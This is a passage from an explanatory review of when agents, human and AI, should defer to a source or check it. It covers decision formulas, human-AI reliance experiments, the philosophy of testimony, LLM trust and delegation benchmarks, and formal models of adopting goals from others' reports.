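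In one scenario, the model assigns three jobs, the first and third in domain X and the second in domain Y. Delegating to a partner incurs no loss in itself, but failures incur losses of 4, 8 and 12 respectively. Using a backup incurs losses of 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 and always succeeds, but reveals nothing about the partner. There is a 70 per cent chance that the partner is good at X, in which case it succeeds nine times in ten. Otherwise it succeeds three times in ten.

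If the first job succeeds, the probability that the partner is good at X rises to 0.875. A software change then has a 40 per cent chance of resetting its ability at X by a coin toss, which lowers the probability to 0.725. The partner would then succeed at the last job with probability 0.735. Delegating that job has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265, or 3.18, which is slightly better than paying 3.5 for the backup. If the first job fails, the expected loss from delegating is 5.88, and the model should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job doesn't change either figure.

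GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, compared with 56.5 to 81.5 per cent for the other six models. The table also covers two groups of scenarios that measure particular skills. In one group of 74, the model has two partners, one of which may later be replaced, and it can pay to test either of them first. Testing was worth paying for in 42 of these scenarios but not in the other 32. In the other group, of 15, the best first decision costs slightly more initially but reveals something useful about a partner.

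| Model | Best decision at all three stages | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Paid more to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
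| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

Together, the models bought 108 of the 224 tests that weren't worth their price, but skipped only 21 of the 294 that were. In 61 of the 108 cases, the test could not have reduced later costs at all. The rest were worth something, but less than their price. In one scenario, a test costing 0.30 reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, and every model except Sol bought it. After its partner passed, Gemini made the best decisions from there on, so its final choices didn't show that it had wasted money on the test. Yujiao Chen's experiments on trust between AI agents also found over-checking.

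Some models that bought too many tests also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, reserving the routes of two advisers has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, and relying on one adviser costs 1.860. But relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, while reserving both routes shows only whether at least one of them worked. Relying on one adviser therefore has a lower expected total cost, 8.68 compared with 9.28. Sonnet and Haiku both reserved two routes. For seven such scenarios, Chu and Huang had a matching version in which the model could pay for an audit to get the information. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven audit versions and in none of the originals.

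Chu and Huang also gave each model 36 pairs of histories to test whether it changed its decision when the evidence called for a change. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed or kept their decisions correctly in every pair, but they didn't always choose the right action. In one pair, the best response was to keep the standard contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to a contract that rewarded good performance after a partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and paid for a guaranteed result after the failure. They were right to buy more protection after the failure than after the success, but they bought too much both times.

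In some scenarios, the model can help a partner improve. In an assembly task, help would raise the first partner's chance of success from 0.55 to 0.775 and the second's from 0.69 to 0.8475. Sonnet helped the first partner, whose reliability would increase more. Helping the second was better, with an expected total cost of 12.4 rather than 14.3, because the later work depended more on that partner.

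The models might have chosen badly because they misjudged how reliable their partners were. To test this, Chu and Huang reran 24 of the scenarios and told the models the exact probabilities at each step. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Across all seven models, 18 of 396 comparable decisions improved and 10 got worse. Qwen seemed to gain most, going from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but mostly because it gave fewer unreadable answers.

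Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per condition, so some of these changes may be variation between runs. Still, most of the remaining problem was choosing what to do with the probabilities, and better probabilities alone didn't fix that. LLM agents doing real work would usually have to estimate the probabilities and costs as well.

### How people use advice when checking is hard

People respond to how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. In the largest mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions if they could see the AI's route drawn on the maze, because a wrong route went through a wall. In the smallest mazes, which were easy to solve anyway, the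 drawn route made no difference. A written list of turns, which takes a lot of effort to follow, was no better than a bare suggestion. In a small trial where the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, and participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions. So people relied less on the AI when c fell and when L rose, as the formula recommends. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, likewise found that features that make answers easier to check, such as links to sources, had the more reliable effects. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes gives readers no way to tell which answer is wrong, and it did not change how much people followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

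Hurried people often defer more. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules, some with timers on the screen. Among participants who saw an AI's recommendation before deciding, those with timers followed it in 59 per cent of the cases where it was wrong or second-best, compared with 41 per cent for those without timers. But they took 41 seconds per alien rather than 76, and their average score was only slightly lower, at 0.74 rather than 0.77. Among participants with no AI, time pressure reduced the average score from 0.66 to 0.51. Following more bad advice was therefore acceptable given the time saved, at least with an AI that scored 0.70 itself.

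Whether deferring is better than checking depends on how reliable the adviser is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues varied the time available and the reliability of an automated aid that helped people find targets in a simulated drone task. Participants depended more on the aid when they were short of time, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) adds that the benefit is smaller when the targets are easy to find, presumably because people then need less help.

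Other experiments also found more reliance on AI under time pressure, but they add less evidence. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1, while participants' confidence in their answers barely changed. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 software developers either one hour or four hours for a programming task. They estimated that AI tools saved developers 45 per cent of the steps in the short sessions and 31 per cent in the long ones. However, they ran the study to test this new measure, and assumed that time pressure increases reliance. Two older kinds of measure, the share of AI-written code that developers kept and their self-reported mental effort, showed no significant difference.

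Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI advice. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the same people worked both with and without timers, and the timers did not significantly increase reliance on bad advice. However, participants who had worked with a timer seemed to keep working fast afterwards. Swaroop and colleagues also describe a study by Cao and others in which people saw the AI's advice only after giving their own answer. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them follow the advice less. Perhaps people in a hurry stay with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

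### Where the rule fails

An agent rarely knows the value of r that the formula requires. For a single decision, it can use its average estimate, but a small doubt can then change the decision. Suppose the driver faces the deadline, so that a check costs 5, and believes that her colleague is probably right 95 per cent of the time but might be right only 80 per cent. If she gives the lower figure even a 4 per cent chance, the check is worth slightly more than it costs, and she should no longer defer.

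Finding out r in advance is useful only if it could change her choice. With the deadline, it would help her to know which figure is right, because she should defer at 95 per cent and check at 80, but without the deadline she should check in either case and would gain nothing from knowing. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) proves the general result for a tool that may have got worse unnoticed. Knowing whether it has got worse is worthless, whatever the agent believed beforehand, if and only if some level of checking is best in both cases.

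An agent might try to estimate r from how often its sources agree. This estimate can be badly wrong if the sources all rely on the same misleading evidence. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, in that case, unanimous decisions may be the most valuable ones to check.

The formula also treats each decision separately, although an agent can learn from a check how to treat the same source next time. An agent that checks only when the immediate benefit outweighs the effort could defer for years to a source that has become unreliable. Occasional checks reduce this danger. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) models players who watch a partner closely until they trust it and then check only occasionally. When checking takes a lot of effort, these players can do better than players who check every time. They do best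 when they meet the partner many times and the stakes are neither very low nor very high.

Deferring is harder to justify when an error would be rare but disastrous. If acting on a false report would cost 100,000, and a check still costs 5 and catches nine errors in ten, the driver should check unless reports like this one are false less than about once in 18,000 times. An ordinary record is too short to establish that. A source that has made 1,000 reports without an error could still plausibly be wrong 3 times in 1,000, and the driver would need about 54,000 correct reports in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the source was reliable enough. An average is also a poor guide for somebody who could not recover from the loss, because later gains could not make up for it. Wang and colleagues therefore let their program act only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a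 serious loss is below a fixed limit.

Finally, an agent may leave other people's losses out of L. Suppose ten ambulance crews hear the same report, and each faces the deadline from the first example. A check gains each crew 4.5 and loses it 5, so all ten defer. Yet if one crew checked and radioed the result to the others in time, the check would gain the ten crews 45 in total. Each crew would rather another one checked. This is free-riding, and copying other people's choices can be too. A dispatcher responsible for all ten crews should count all ten losses and send somebody to look at the river.

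## How trust is earned, lost and misplaced

To decide whether to defer to her colleague or check, the driver must estimate how reliable he is from what she has seen of him. If she has seen nothing, she has to pick a starting estimate.

### Before there is a record

Suppose the colleague joined this morning, and the first thing he tells her is that the short road is safe. David Hume argued in 1748 that people believe witnesses only because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. Those who follow him hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to accept a report. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them, so a hearer may accept a report unless she has reason to doubt it. He pointed out that young children believe almost anything and become more cautious as they grow up. If belief in testimony came from experience, he argued,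 they would be the hardest people to convince.

Hume's view doesn't easily explain where the positive reasons come from. Few people have checked enough reports themselves to have such reasons, and someone who looks up a doctor's statement in a textbook is only comparing one piece of testimony with another. Reid's view is little help when two strangers contradict each other. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, also point out that people seeking an expert's advice typically want more than an absence of doubt before they follow it.

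Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed in 2010 that people accept most of what they hear but exercise "epistemic vigilance". They watch, mostly without noticing, for signs that a speaker is incompetent or dishonest, or that a claim clashes with what they already know. Pedestrians on a busy street similarly don't study one another, but react quickly when somebody is about to walk into them. Sperber and colleagues argue partly from evolution. If listeners had no such defence, speakers would exploit them so often that listening would stop being worthwhile.

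Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, argued in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. Propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and people who accept a false rumour often don't act as if it were true. In 2016, many Americans endorsed a rumour that a pizza restaurant in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle to free the children. Others left one-star reviews, which suggests they weren't convinced that children were locked inside.

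Mercier's evidence is strongest for claims that conflict with what people already believe. Vigilant listeners have far fewer clues that a claim is false when it is plausible and the speaker seems normal, as when a well-meaning colleague wrongly reports that a road is dry. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people are vigilant in this way but sees no reason to think that vigilance lets them tell good sources from bad ones in long-running disputes.

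### Counting successes

Once the colleague has made some reports and the driver has found out which were true, she can count. A simple method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to his record:

estimated reliability = (correct reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

With no record, this gives 1/2. If he has been right 8 times out of 10, it gives 9/12, or 0.75. Without the imaginary reports, she would conclude after a single correct report that he is always right.

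A driver who agreed with Reid could start with a more generous imaginary record, say nine successes and one failure. She would put a new colleague's reliability at 0.9, and after 8 correct reports out of 10 she would lower it to 17/20, or 0.85. After 80 correct reports out of 100, the generous start gives 0.81 and the neutral one 0.79. The starting point therefore matters a great deal when a colleague is new, but has very little effect once there is a long record.

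Her starting point also affects how soon she can stop checking. In the earlier example with a deadline, she could defer to a source that was right at least 94.4 per cent of the time. If she has no information of her own about the road, she needs 16 correct reports in a row to reach that figure from the neutral start, and 8 from the generous start. With the neutral start, a single error raises the number of correct reports needed from 16 to 33. Trust can therefore take longer to regain than to earn, even if the listener holds no grudge and only counts correct and incorrect reports.

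Plain counting works badly if the source changes. Suppose a colleague was right 100 times and has now been wrong three times in a row, perhaps because his gauge has broken. Plain counting still gives him 0.96. If the driver instead reduces the weight of every past report by a tenth each time a new one comes in, her estimate falls to 0.69. But with that discount, all the reports together never weigh more than ten new ones, so even a perfect source can't get above 11/12, or 0.92, and she could never defer to anybody under that deadline.

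The conditions under which a partner built its record also matter. Chu and Huang note that a partner that succeeded with help has given little evidence that it can manage alone. Designers of software agents have long tried to combine track records with other information. Among the systems *Σ-Mem* (2026) lists, TRAVOS estimated trust from the outcomes of past interactions, FIRE added information about an agent's role and certified references, and REGRET took social relationships into account.

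### Confidence

An adviser's confidence can be useful even when his overall record is poor, as long as he is more confident when he is more likely to be right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) tested this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. They asked 46 people to judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. After each judgment, participants heard one of four virtual advisers say either "I'm sure" or "I think", and could then revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. In each pair, one adviser was well calibrated and always right when sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to his accuracy.

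All four advisers said "I'm sure" half the time. The calibrated adviser with 60 per cent accuracy was right every time he said he was sure, and 20 per cent of the time when he didn't. A listener who knew this could believe the confident answers, reverse the others, and be right 90 per cent of the time, which is better than anyone could do by following the uncalibrated adviser with 80 per cent accuracy.

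Participants rated accurate advisers and calibrated advisers as more competent, and these advisers also influenced their answers more. Confident advice was generally more influential, and confidence had a larger effect when the adviser was calibrated.

Confident wording alone is weak evidence that an answer is right, especially from a language model, which can produce it easily. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four AI agents are asked which property of a sound wave stays the same when it enters a denser medium. One agent correctly names frequency and calls this a non-negotiable law. The others name wavelength, resonance and direction, and describe their answers as "unequivocally" correct or beyond denial.

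### Agreement with one's own view

An agent can't easily track how often a source is right if nobody reveals the truth. A driver who avoids a road because a source says it is flooded may never learn whether it was. But she usually knows whether the source agreed with her, and this can be a surprisingly good substitute for knowing whether the source was right.

Suppose a judge is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

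P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with an 80 per cent adviser on 62 per cent of questions and with a 60 per cent adviser on 54 per cent. She can therefore tell which adviser is better without learning any of the correct answers, although she would underestimate both if she took the agreement rate as their accuracy. If she were only guessing, she would agree with every adviser half the time and learn nothing about any of them.

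She can do better by using her confidence. If she is certain of her answer, an adviser who disagrees is almost certainly wrong. If she was guessing, she learns little about him from his disagreement. Pescetelli and Yeung call this method agreement-in-confidence. In the experiment with four advisers, only half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, yet the other half seemed to judge the advisers about as well. The evidence from that half alone is weaker. More accurate and better calibrated advisers influenced them more, but the differences in how competent they rated the advisers fell just short of statistical significance.

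The method fails when judge and adviser make the same mistakes, as people who read the same newspaper may. In another experiment, also with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right 60 per cent of the time but agreed with the participant 80 per cent of the time, because he usually repeated the participant's errors. Another was right 80 per cent of the time but agreed 60 per cent of the time, because he rarely made those errors and so could correct them.

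Participants who got no feedback rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent. Accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings, but it had a small effect on how far they changed their answers. Participants who got feedback paid more attention to accuracy but still favoured advisers who agreed with them. Participants also gave more weight to an adviser who usually agreed with them when he disagreed, so they had formed an opinion of the adviser and weren't just responding to agreement each time.

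A careful judge could have noticed that the adviser shared some of her errors, but only if she knew how often she was wrong. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, even a perfect adviser would agree with her only 70 per cent of the time. An adviser who agrees 80 per cent of the time must therefore be making some of the same mistakes.

Pescetelli and Yeung's last experiment tested whether trust in an adviser depended on the participant's confidence as well as on agreement. All three advisers were right 70 per cent of the time and agreed with the participant 58 per cent of the time, but they differed in when they agreed. The first tended to support correct answers that the participant was already sure of, the second tended to support correct answers that the participant was unsure of, and the third took no account of confidence. Without feedback, participants trusted the first adviser most,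 although his lead over the second was not statistically reliable. With feedback, they gave the highest rating to the second adviser, who was the most useful because he helped when they were unsure.

In computer simulations by Pescetelli and Yeung, agents that used this method without feedback came to trust others who shared their bias and distrust the rest. This did not happen when the agents received feedback.

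### Recognising an expert

Agreement is no use to someone who has no opinion worth comparing. A patient whose two specialists disagree about surgery can't grade them by her own views on surgery. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/expert problem, and in 2001 he proposed five things that a novice can look at:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- whether other experts agree
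- what people who assess experts think, including those who award credentials
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

Levy argues that novices can't use these criteria to settle a serious dispute, because applying them takes expertise they lack. A well-prepared lobbyist may out-argue a real scientist who is a poor debater. Agreement among experts counts for more if they reached their views independently, but good scientists constantly rely on one another's work, and a novice can't tell when they rely on it too much. Dissenters may also have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, allied himself with campaigners who set out to cast doubt on mainstream science. Mainstream scientists also compete for money and prestige, so a novice who wonders about motives will find reasons to worry about both sides.

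Even track records, which look more promising, often show that someone can do a job but not whether their advice was right. If your new brake pads work, you know that your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether you needed new ones. In public controversies, the two sides also dispute what happened. Researchers disagree even about whether the recession after 2008 raised or lowered the number of deaths, although deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure.

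Levy compares the novice to a virologist who makes confident judgments about economics. Philosophers call this "epistemic trespassing" and regard such judgments as unreliable. A novice who judges a dispute between experts is in a worse position because they have no expertise in either field.

Levy thinks people use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a television channel will trust the experts it invites. Both may check credentials equally carefully. If one of them ends up believing a fraud, it is usually because they started with a bad source, and more checking of the same kind wouldn't help. Levy therefore recommends changing the environment so that the signs of expertise match reliability more closely. Similarly, when towns grew too large for everyone to know which shopkeepers were honest,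 buyers and sellers came to rely on regulation and trade associations.

Levy's argument shows that the criteria won't identify the right expert in every dispute, but it is less convincing as a reason to think they carry no information. By Bayes' rule, a credential is evidence that an expert is reliable as long as reliable experts have it more often than unreliable ones, even if many frauds have it too. Levy could reply that novices need testimony to know how common frauds are. That is true, and a novice surrounded by bad sources will get that wrong as well. But Levy concedes that track records can settle disputes when everyone can see the results, and says that such disputes tend not to last. The controversies that remain are the ones the criteria couldn't settle, so they are a poor guide to how well the criteria work for someone choosing a mechanic.

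When the truth is revealed, trust in the right people can grow without anyone judging credentials or arguments. Douven and Kriegeskorte simulated this using 376 people's estimates of the probability that each of 1,200 factual claims was true. Each simulated agent had an urn that started with one ball for every agent, including itself. In every round, the agent picked a claim, drew a ball, and compared its own estimate with that of the agent it had drawn. The simulation then revealed the truth, and the agent added a ball for whichever of the two was closer.

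After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, agents that classified more claims correctly tended to be consulted more often by others (a correlation of about 0.81). When the agents pooled their urns, much as people share reputations, accurate agents became popular faster.

Douven and Kriegeskorte stress that no agent reasons about track records, but an urn full of past winners is effectively a track record. They also report that agents scored better with consultation than they would have alone, but this was guaranteed, because the simulation credited an agent with the other's estimate only if it was closer to the truth. The correlation is better evidence that the method finds good judges. A patient choosing between surgeons could use the method only if she, or people whose reports she trusts, could see how earlier operations turned out.

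### How AI agents come to trust a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) charges language models for checking, to measure how they respond to a teammate's record. Four agents, A, B, C and D, try to escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own. For the other puzzles, an agent sees who has endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

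In each round, an agent may pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the survivors, who keep their remaining coins, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

The model being tested plays A, B and C. D follows a script, so Chen can decide when it gives a wrong answer. The others have to infer that D was wrong, for example because someone who checked D's puzzle endorsed a different answer, or because a volunteer died.

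Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of previous games. If the version with memory checks less after playing with a reliable D, Chen counts the difference as trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game. Its last column shows how many of the model's deaths, across all games with an unreliable D, happened because nobody volunteered.

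| Model | No memory | D always right | Reduction | D wrong in first game only | Deaths from nobody volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 | 99% |

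Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. One Opus agent explained that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". GPT-5.4-mini checked little to begin with, and Chen is inconsistent about whether the model's smaller reduction was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost as much as before.

These reductions measure trust in the whole team more than trust in D. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7 per cent of its checks at D, so nearly all the checks it gave up had been on its other teammates, which were copies of itself. The models' responses to a mistake by D are better evidence of trust in a particular partner. When D was wrong in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its later checks at D, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28 per cent, up from 3 per cent without memory. Opus and Sonnet didn't single D out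 after one mistake.

Models also withdrew trust they had already formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Sonnet made 2.87 checks per game, compared with 2.20 when D was always right, and Opus made 2.51, compared with 1.33.

Chen found that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. When D was reliable, models checked it much less within a few games. After D had failed, most models had only partly reduced their checking by the end of the eleven games. The simple success count also predicts slow recovery, so slow recovery doesn't show that the models overreacted. Sonnet was an exception, in that a single mistake in the first game made no difference to how much it checked overall.

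The timing of D's mistakes mattered as well as their number. After D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D, compared with 24 per cent when D failed in games 1 and 5. The figures for Opus were 53 and 37 per cent. Plain counting can't explain this, because D made two mistakes either way. Giving recent reports more weight would predict the opposite result, because the mistake in game 5 is the more recent one. Chen suggests that the models remember their partner's history as a short story, in which two mistakes in a row become "D is unreliable" while two separate ones don't. This is plausible, since the models carried their memories from game to game as a written summary.

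Clustering D's mistakes mainly changed whom the models checked. Sonnet and Opus made almost the same total number of checks whether the mistakes were together or apart. The effect of an established record varied by model. By the last three games, Opus aimed fewer checks at D if the two mistakes had come after three good games than if they had come at the start (39 per cent compared with 55). GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more checks at D when the good games came first (92 per cent compared with 82 for GPT-5.1, and 43 compared with 21 for Gemini). Opus seems to have trusted D more after the mistakes if D had a good record beforehand, while the other two trusted it less.

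Trusting models did better in this game. GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every schedule of mistakes, and Flash had the lowest. Flash survived only 44 per cent of the time when D was unreliable, and 99 per cent of its deaths came when nobody volunteered. The order of the models in between depended on how reliable D was. When D was always right, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1, with 3.79 coins per game compared with 3.80, while Sonnet earned 3.08. When D failed in the first two games, Gemini fell to 1.92 and Sonnet only to 2.71.

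These results don't establish that a lack of trust killed Flash's agents. Flash may have been slow to volunteer for some other reason, and the game heavily penalizes hesitation. If a wrong password killed the whole team, checking would be worth more. Chu and Huang also warn that how often a model checks is a poor measure of whether its trust is well calibrated. Chen ran only five to ten series of games for each model and schedule, and limits the conclusions to the six releases tested, which newer models have since replaced.

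### Training models to use a record

In Chen's game, agents can't see their teammates' answers without paying. When models can see a peer's answer and reasoning, they may give little weight to the peer's history. Zhou and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, the answers of two peers on mathematics and programming questions. One peer had been right in all five previous rounds and the other wrong in all five. Zhou and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers.

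They then swapped the peers' roles, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. When the models could see the peers' reasoning, their accuracy hardly changed: it was 84–86 per cent before the swap and 81–89 per cent after it. The models were evidently judging the answers rather than relying on the record. This usually led them to the right answer here, so it isn't a fault in itself.

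Deferring to peers becomes a fault when none of their answers is right. In a test where both peers were wrong, the models' accuracy fell to between 20 and 49 per cent, and to between 5 and 14 per cent when they saw only the peers' answers, without the reasoning. On the mathematics questions, Qwen scored 5 per cent in this answers-only condition, compared with 65 per cent when trained to work alone.

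Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, has two steps. The model first receives only the peers' history, and either writes a profile of each peer or names the most trustworthy one. It then receives this assessment with the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Because the model can't see the new answers while assessing the peers, it has to judge the peers by their history.

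In the version with the most supervision, training rewards the model for naming the reliable peer in the first step and for answering correctly in the second. The two steps need to be separate. When Zhou and colleagues added the reward for naming the peer but left the task in one piece, Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 73 to 62 per cent, because it learned to guess which peer was reliable from the current answers. With the task split, accuracy rose to 81 per cent, and to 100 per cent when the peers' reasoning was visible.

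The larger tests used four peers and two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro (many subjects) and GPQA (advanced science). In the harder condition, one peer was always right and the other three gave deliberately altered reasoning that led to wrong answers. When only the answers were visible, the method raised Qwen 3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro from 70 to 82 per cent. Qwen 3-30B, which is about eight times larger but had no access to the history, scored 76 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's score on GPQA rose from 90 to 100 per cent without extra training.

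The test sets were small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so Gemini's improvement amounts to four questions. The gains were also less consistent when the other peers were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In that condition, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 92.5 to 85 per cent on GPQA. The strong peer was also Gemini 3 Flash, so the model had little to learn from that peer.

The history contained questions and the peers' answers, but no answer key. To work out which peer had been reliable, a model had to judge for itself which past answers were right, much as the participants without feedback did in the dots experiment. Strong models named the reliable peer at least 85 per cent of the time on both sets. The two small Qwen models did so 82 to 99 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 40 to 53 per cent on GPQA, where guessing would give 25. So the method helps least when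 a model can't answer the past questions itself, which is often when it most needs a reliable peer.

A model that has learned to rely on its peers' track records also does worse when those records mislead. Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with models that used their method, so that the peer with the best record now gave a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, with only the peers' answers visible, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 97 to 47 per cent, below the 86 per cent it scored without peers. GPT-5-mini's score fell only from 86 to 81 per cent, perhaps because it gave more weight to its own view of the question.

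## Taking over another agent's goals

So far the driver has used her colleague's messages only to decide what to believe. Messages can also change what she tries to do. Suppose that on the way to the hospital she acquires a new goal, to collect an injured man who lives by the river. She could have got it from other people in three ways:

- A colleague reports that the man has broken his leg. She already wants to help injured people, so she decides to fetch him, whether or not the colleague wants her to.
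- The dispatcher, who assigns jobs to the crews, instructs her to fetch him.
- The colleague asks her to fetch him as a favour, because the man is his neighbour. She agrees because she likes the colleague, because he will cover her shift on Sunday, or because crews at her station do such things for one another.

She drives to the same house in every case, but different discoveries would make her turn back. If she acted on the report, she would drop the goal once she learned the leg was only bruised. If the dispatcher sent her, she would normally carry on until the dispatcher cancelled the job. If she was doing her colleague a favour, she would stop when he no longer wanted it, or, if they had made a trade, when he backed out of Sunday. An agent that has forgotten where a goal came from can't tell which of these discoveries should make it stop.

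### Goals that follow from beliefs

Trust in a source should affect how readily its reports create goals, and da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2008), in *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs*, built a formal model in which it does. Their agent has beliefs, desires, and rules that connect them, such as "if the house has a garden, is near the centre of town and is not close to an airport, I want to buy it". Each belief has a strength B between 0 and 1. When a source that the agent trusts to degree α confirms the belief, its new strength is

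B + α(1 − B)

If the source denies it, the new strength is B(1 − α). α is the share of the agent's remaining doubt that a confirming report removes, which differs from the source's reliability. A confirming report from a source with an α of 0.5 halves the doubt, but under Bayes' rule a source that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions should have no influence.

Each desire has a threshold, and a belief supports the desire only if the belief is at least that strong. A doctor, for example, may need to trust a test result more before she operates than before she prescribes an antibiotic. The desire is as strong as the weakest belief that supports it.

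Suppose the driver has heard nothing about the neighbour, so her belief that he is injured starts at 0. Her colleague radios that he has broken his leg, and she trusts her colleague on this to degree 0.5, which raises her belief to 0.5. If her threshold is 0.4 for phoning him and 0.6 for driving to his house, she now wants to phone him, with strength 0.5, and has no desire to drive there. If a second source whom she trusts to the same degree confirms the injury, her belief rises to 0.75 and she wants to do both. If a third such source then denies it, her belief falls to 0.375 and she wants to do neither.

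If the denial had come first, it would have had nothing to reduce, and the two confirmations would have left her at 0.75. This is a weakness of the formula, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer regardless of the order of the reports. The formula would also give 0.75 if the first colleague had simply repeated himself.

In this model, an agent considers sets of desires for which it is sufficiently certain of a workable plan, and adopts the set it prefers as its goals. It can compare sets by multiplying each desire's usefulness by its strength and adding the results. Suppose getting the patient to hospital is worth 100, fetching the neighbour is worth 60, and the driver has no time for both. Taking the patient scores 100 and fetching the neighbour scores 60 × 0.75, or 45, so she drives on. Even complete trust in the report would have raised the score for fetching the neighbour only to 60.

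A single report can produce several goals, because some rules derive desires from other desires. If the driver wants to fetch the man, she may also want a second stretcher, and so want another crew to meet her. da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi give an algorithm that follows these consequences through the rules until nothing more changes. The other crew may then have a goal that depends on a report they never heard, about a broken leg.

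The model also ranks the conditions in each rule by importance and uses only the most important ones that pass the threshold. This works well in the house example. If the garden matters most to the buyer and only a completely untrusted source says there is one, the buyer doesn't want the house, even if trusted sources confirm everything else.

The model works less well for a surgeon whose rule is to operate if the patient is in danger of death, is not allergic to the anaesthetic, is not extremely anaemic and is not a child. The danger and the allergy matter equally, and more than the rest. The surgeon is certain of the danger, but a nurse whom she trusts to degree 0.8 reports an allergy. Because she counts only completely trusted information, the model leaves the allergy out, and her desire to operate has full strength. da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi defend this result on the ground that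 the patient will die otherwise, which is reasonable in this case. But by their definitions, the surgeon would ignore the allergy and want to operate just as strongly even if she were certain of it. The condition "not allergic" would then have a strength of 0, which also fails the threshold, and the model drops a failed condition as long as an equally important one holds.

### Knowing better and being in charge

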